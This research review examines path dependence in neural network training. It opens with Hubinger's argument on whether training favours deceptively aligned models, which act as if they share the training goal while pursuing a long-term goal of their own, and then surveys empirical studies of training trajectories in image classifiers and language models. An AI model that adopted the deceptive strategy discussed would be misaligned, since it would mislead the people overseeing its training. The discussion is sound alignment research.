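For the case of high path dependence, he asks how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. All three routes start with a model that relies on rough stand-ins for the goal. In a game where the coin always lies at the right-hand end, for example, the model may have learned to go right. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these stand-ins before it learned that it was in training, which is unlikely because each refinement improves performance less than the last. A model that instead uses a pointer to the goal avoids that problem, but a slightly wrong pointer lowers performance, so training would have to correct it many times.

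Hubinger thinks the deceptive route is shorter because training only has to turn an existing proxy goal into a long-term one. The model's ordinary planning then leads it to act as though it shared the training objective, which immediately improves performance. After that, the content of the goal barely affects the loss, so gradient descent does little to correct it.

If path dependence is low, the path training takes doesn't matter, so he compares the finished models on simplicity and speed. Simplicity favours deception, because an internally aligned model has to store a full description of a complicated goal, while a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, however simple. Speed counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out what training rewards each time it runs. Which model training produces therefore depends on how strongly it favours simple solutions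 over fast ones.

One commenter questioned whether the high-path-dependence argument involves path dependence at all. If every step lowers the loss on the same training data, the order of the examples should make little difference to the updates, and every run should end in the same place. Hubinger's argument can still hold as a claim about the most probable route. But some runs would then take other routes, so the argument would be weaker evidence about any particular model.

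Another reply challenged the simplicity comparison, arguing that to perform well, a deceptive model also needs a full description of the training goal somewhere in its knowledge of the world, and a way to point to it. An aligned model could presumably use the same description and pointer, which would remove much of the difference. Hubinger thinks a deceptive model works out the goal while running, so its weights needn't specify it. The disagreement then depends on whether a correct pointer takes much longer to specify than an arbitrary long-term goal, which neither side measured.

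Hubinger cites two examples as evidence of high path dependence. The BERT runs scored alike on MNLI but differently on HANS, and in reinforcement learning the same setup can succeed with one seed and fail with another. He cites grokking as evidence of low path dependence, arguing that every run eventually reaches the exact algorithm. That evidence looks weaker now that researchers have examined the insides of such networks and found different frequencies in different runs.

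Hubinger also cites research that compares the probability that gradient descent finds a particular model with the probability that random weights produce it, counting only random weights that perform well. The two probabilities are similar. This suggests that we could predict the odds of each outcome without following training step by step, but runs can still disagree. If the odds are 60% for one rule and 40% for another, two runs will differ almost half the time. Overall, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. None of this evidence comes from models with long-term goals, so applying it to deceptive alignment is a large extrapolation.

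### One path through many predictions

The best evidence for a common path comes from image classifiers. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, image augmentation and seed. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 usable snapshots.

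They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to ten classes for each of 50,000 training images. Since each set of ten adds up to 1, this takes 450,000 numbers. The distance between two snapshots is

distance = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

where pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two snapshots give to class c for image n, and N is the number of images. Identical predictions have a distance of 0. A network that gives every class 10% is 1.15 from the correct labels.

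Mao and colleagues then looked for a small number of axes that preserve these distances, much as one could reconstruct a map from a table of distances between cities. Three axes captured 76% of the structure in the distances, and fifty captured 98%. On test images, they captured 63% and 95%. A much smaller experiment on ImageNet gave similar results.

One study compared whole training runs by matching snapshots that had made equal progress from uniform guessing towards the correct labels, so a slow run and a fast run could count as following the same path. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Networks of one architecture with different seeds followed very similar paths. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one but made more progress per step.

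Mao and colleagues also trained networks of one architecture on randomly assigned labels, then switched to the correct ones. By the time these networks had made about 27% of the possible progress, usually within three epochs, most were within 0.15 of networks that had started normally. Two ordinary configurations were typically about that far apart. The networks' predictions had largely recovered from the training on random labels, even though these runs used no weight decay.

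Some of the similarity is unavoidable because every successful network has to move from near-uniform guesses to the correct labels on training images, so only the stages in between could have varied much. Mao and colleagues suggest that these stages vary so little because all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. Architectures separated more clearly on test images, where successful networks don't have to end at the correct labels.

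Two networks can also disagree on some images even when the distance between them is small. Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes with 99% confidence, agree on 96% of images and contradict each other on the rest. The distance is 0 where they agree and 1.61 where they don't, so the average is only 0.065. Even a distance of 0 wouldn't show that two networks share representations or circuits, because networks can compute the same outputs from different hidden activity.

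### Optional detours

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the weights instead of the predictions. They trained networks from 40 random seeds on each of several tasks and recorded 14 summary measures throughout training, such as the overall size of the weights and how much they varied. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how runs move between them. The fitted model shows the paths that runs take through these states, which can be a single path or can fork.

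On clock addition with p = 113, all the runs started in the same state and reached low loss in the same later state, but some moved directly between the two and others passed through one or two extra states. The direct runs generalised sooner, in some cases by thousands of epochs. Their weights shrank by a moderate amount just after memorisation, while those of the slower runs shrank too little or too much. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it generalise later.

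For clock addition, the share of time runs spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in when they generalised. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run that generalises late has to spend longer in the states before generalisation. Some runs skip certain states, which is more informative.

All 40 seeds of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 passed through the same states in the same order, with no forks. This was due to the setup rather than the task, because the map forked when Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and the connections that let signals skip layers. Runs on the fast branch then needed an average of 3,530 steps to reach the accuracy threshold, compared with 7,260 on the slow branch. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches had the opposite effect on clock addition, removing its forks and making training about 30 times faster.

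These detours mostly affect when a run reaches a solution. The summary measures don't distinguish one frequency from another, so two runs could follow the same line on the map and finish with different circuits. Runs on different branches could also finish with the same circuit.

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training history affects the finished network. They trained networks on the same tasks in two ways, so that some grokked and others improved steadily on training and test data together. A conference abstract of this work, *Same features, different encodings*, lists the tasks as clock addition, handwritten digits, and recognising phases of a simple model of magnetism. Both kinds of training produced the same features, but the networks sometimes stored them with very different efficiency. Under some conditions, the researchers could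 compress the steadily trained networks to a twenty-fifth of their size, five times the compression they achieved with grokked ones.

### Two tasks in opposite orders

Most of these comparisons change the training recipe, so the networks' final training conditions differ too. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, kept the final conditions the same and changed only the early training. Each experiment used a pair of small convolutional networks with identical starting weights.

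1. One network trained for ten epochs on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then for ten on 5 to 9. The other saw the two sets in the opposite order.
2. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.
3. Mutlu compared them at checkpoints, using 1 minus the average CKA of two hidden layers as the difference score.

Of 20 pairs, 16 reached at least 97% accuracy with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points within 10,000 steps of shared training. When they first met that standard, their average difference score was 0.139, and the paired networks disagreed on 3.1% of images. By Mao and colleagues' measure, networks that disagree that much could still count as following the same path.

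More shared training didn't close the gap. In a separate set of five pairs, the score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 steps to 0.190 at 50,000, or about 128 passes through the shared data, though the rise could be chance. A further experiment used upright and rotated digits, with all ten labels in both early tasks. It gave a similar score of 0.162, so the effect doesn't depend on learning the classes separately.

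It is less clear that the order of the tasks caused the difference, because Mutlu reports no pairs that saw the tasks in the same order and differed only by ordinary training noise. Kwok and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance at the start of training can make copies end up with different representations, so reversing two tasks might separate networks simply because it is another disturbance. A score of 0.15 would be much stronger evidence that task order matters if networks with matching histories scored 0.02 than if they scored 0.14.

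One result suggests that the order of training had a consistent effect. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 steps and trained new linear classifiers on their hidden activity. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers did about half a percentage point better on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first, and this held for 15 of the 20 pairs. With 500 examples, the difference was negligible. The two networks in each pair therefore held nearly the same information about the digits, but its arrangement in the network that learned 0 to 4 first may have made it slightly easier to extract from few examples.

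This is a single-author preprint about a small network trained on an easy task without weight decay, so the extra training steps may have done little to remove the effects of earlier training. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would show whether those effects are hard to remove or whether this training setup didn't remove them.

The type of unit may matter too. A standard ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image gets no gradient, so it can't change. Mutlu replaced the standard units with "leaky" ones, which always pass on some gradient, and kept the learning rate the same. The final score fell in all five pairs, from an average of 0.155 to 0.115. This is suggestive, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

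### The order of language-model data

For language models, the broad course of training seems robust to changes in both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training. It reports broadly consistent findings across runs from the PolyPythias collection that varied the starting weights and the data order separately, though it used only three runs of each kind.

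*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic measures of difficulty, then used hidden Markov models to identify phases in their training. The models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders, but the time they spent in each phase differed. Some measures of instability differed between orders in small models, but these differences were smaller in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed when models saw text from different sources, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

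Data order can still affect how well a model performs. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three ordered runs had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and retrained. The shuffled runs did worse. But picking each ordered run's best checkpoint gives it an advantage over a fresh run, so some of the difference may come from selection.

A larger change to the early data had a clearer effect. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters spent the first half of pretraining on a different data distribution before switching to English. At all three sizes, they ended with substantially higher loss on English than models that started with English. The models were small relative to their training data, so models with more spare capacity might recover better. If the comparison models also saw more English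 in total, some of the gap would be due to the amount of English rather than its timing.

These studies measured loss, performance and broad phases of training. A model could reach a higher loss because it learned the same circuits less well, or because its early data led it to learn different ones. Comparing heads or circuits between models with different early data would test more directly how training history affects structure.

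Pretraining is part of a fine-tuned model's history. Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argued that fine-tuning depends more on the seed when pretraining stops early. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often have loss barriers between them, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, don't. Kirk therefore expected fine-tuning to give varied results for the largest language models, whose developers stop training well before the loss levels off. The post is openly speculative, and Kwok and colleagues later found that more pretraining sometimes raised the barriers for MultiBERT and OLMo, which is evidence against a simple version of the idea.
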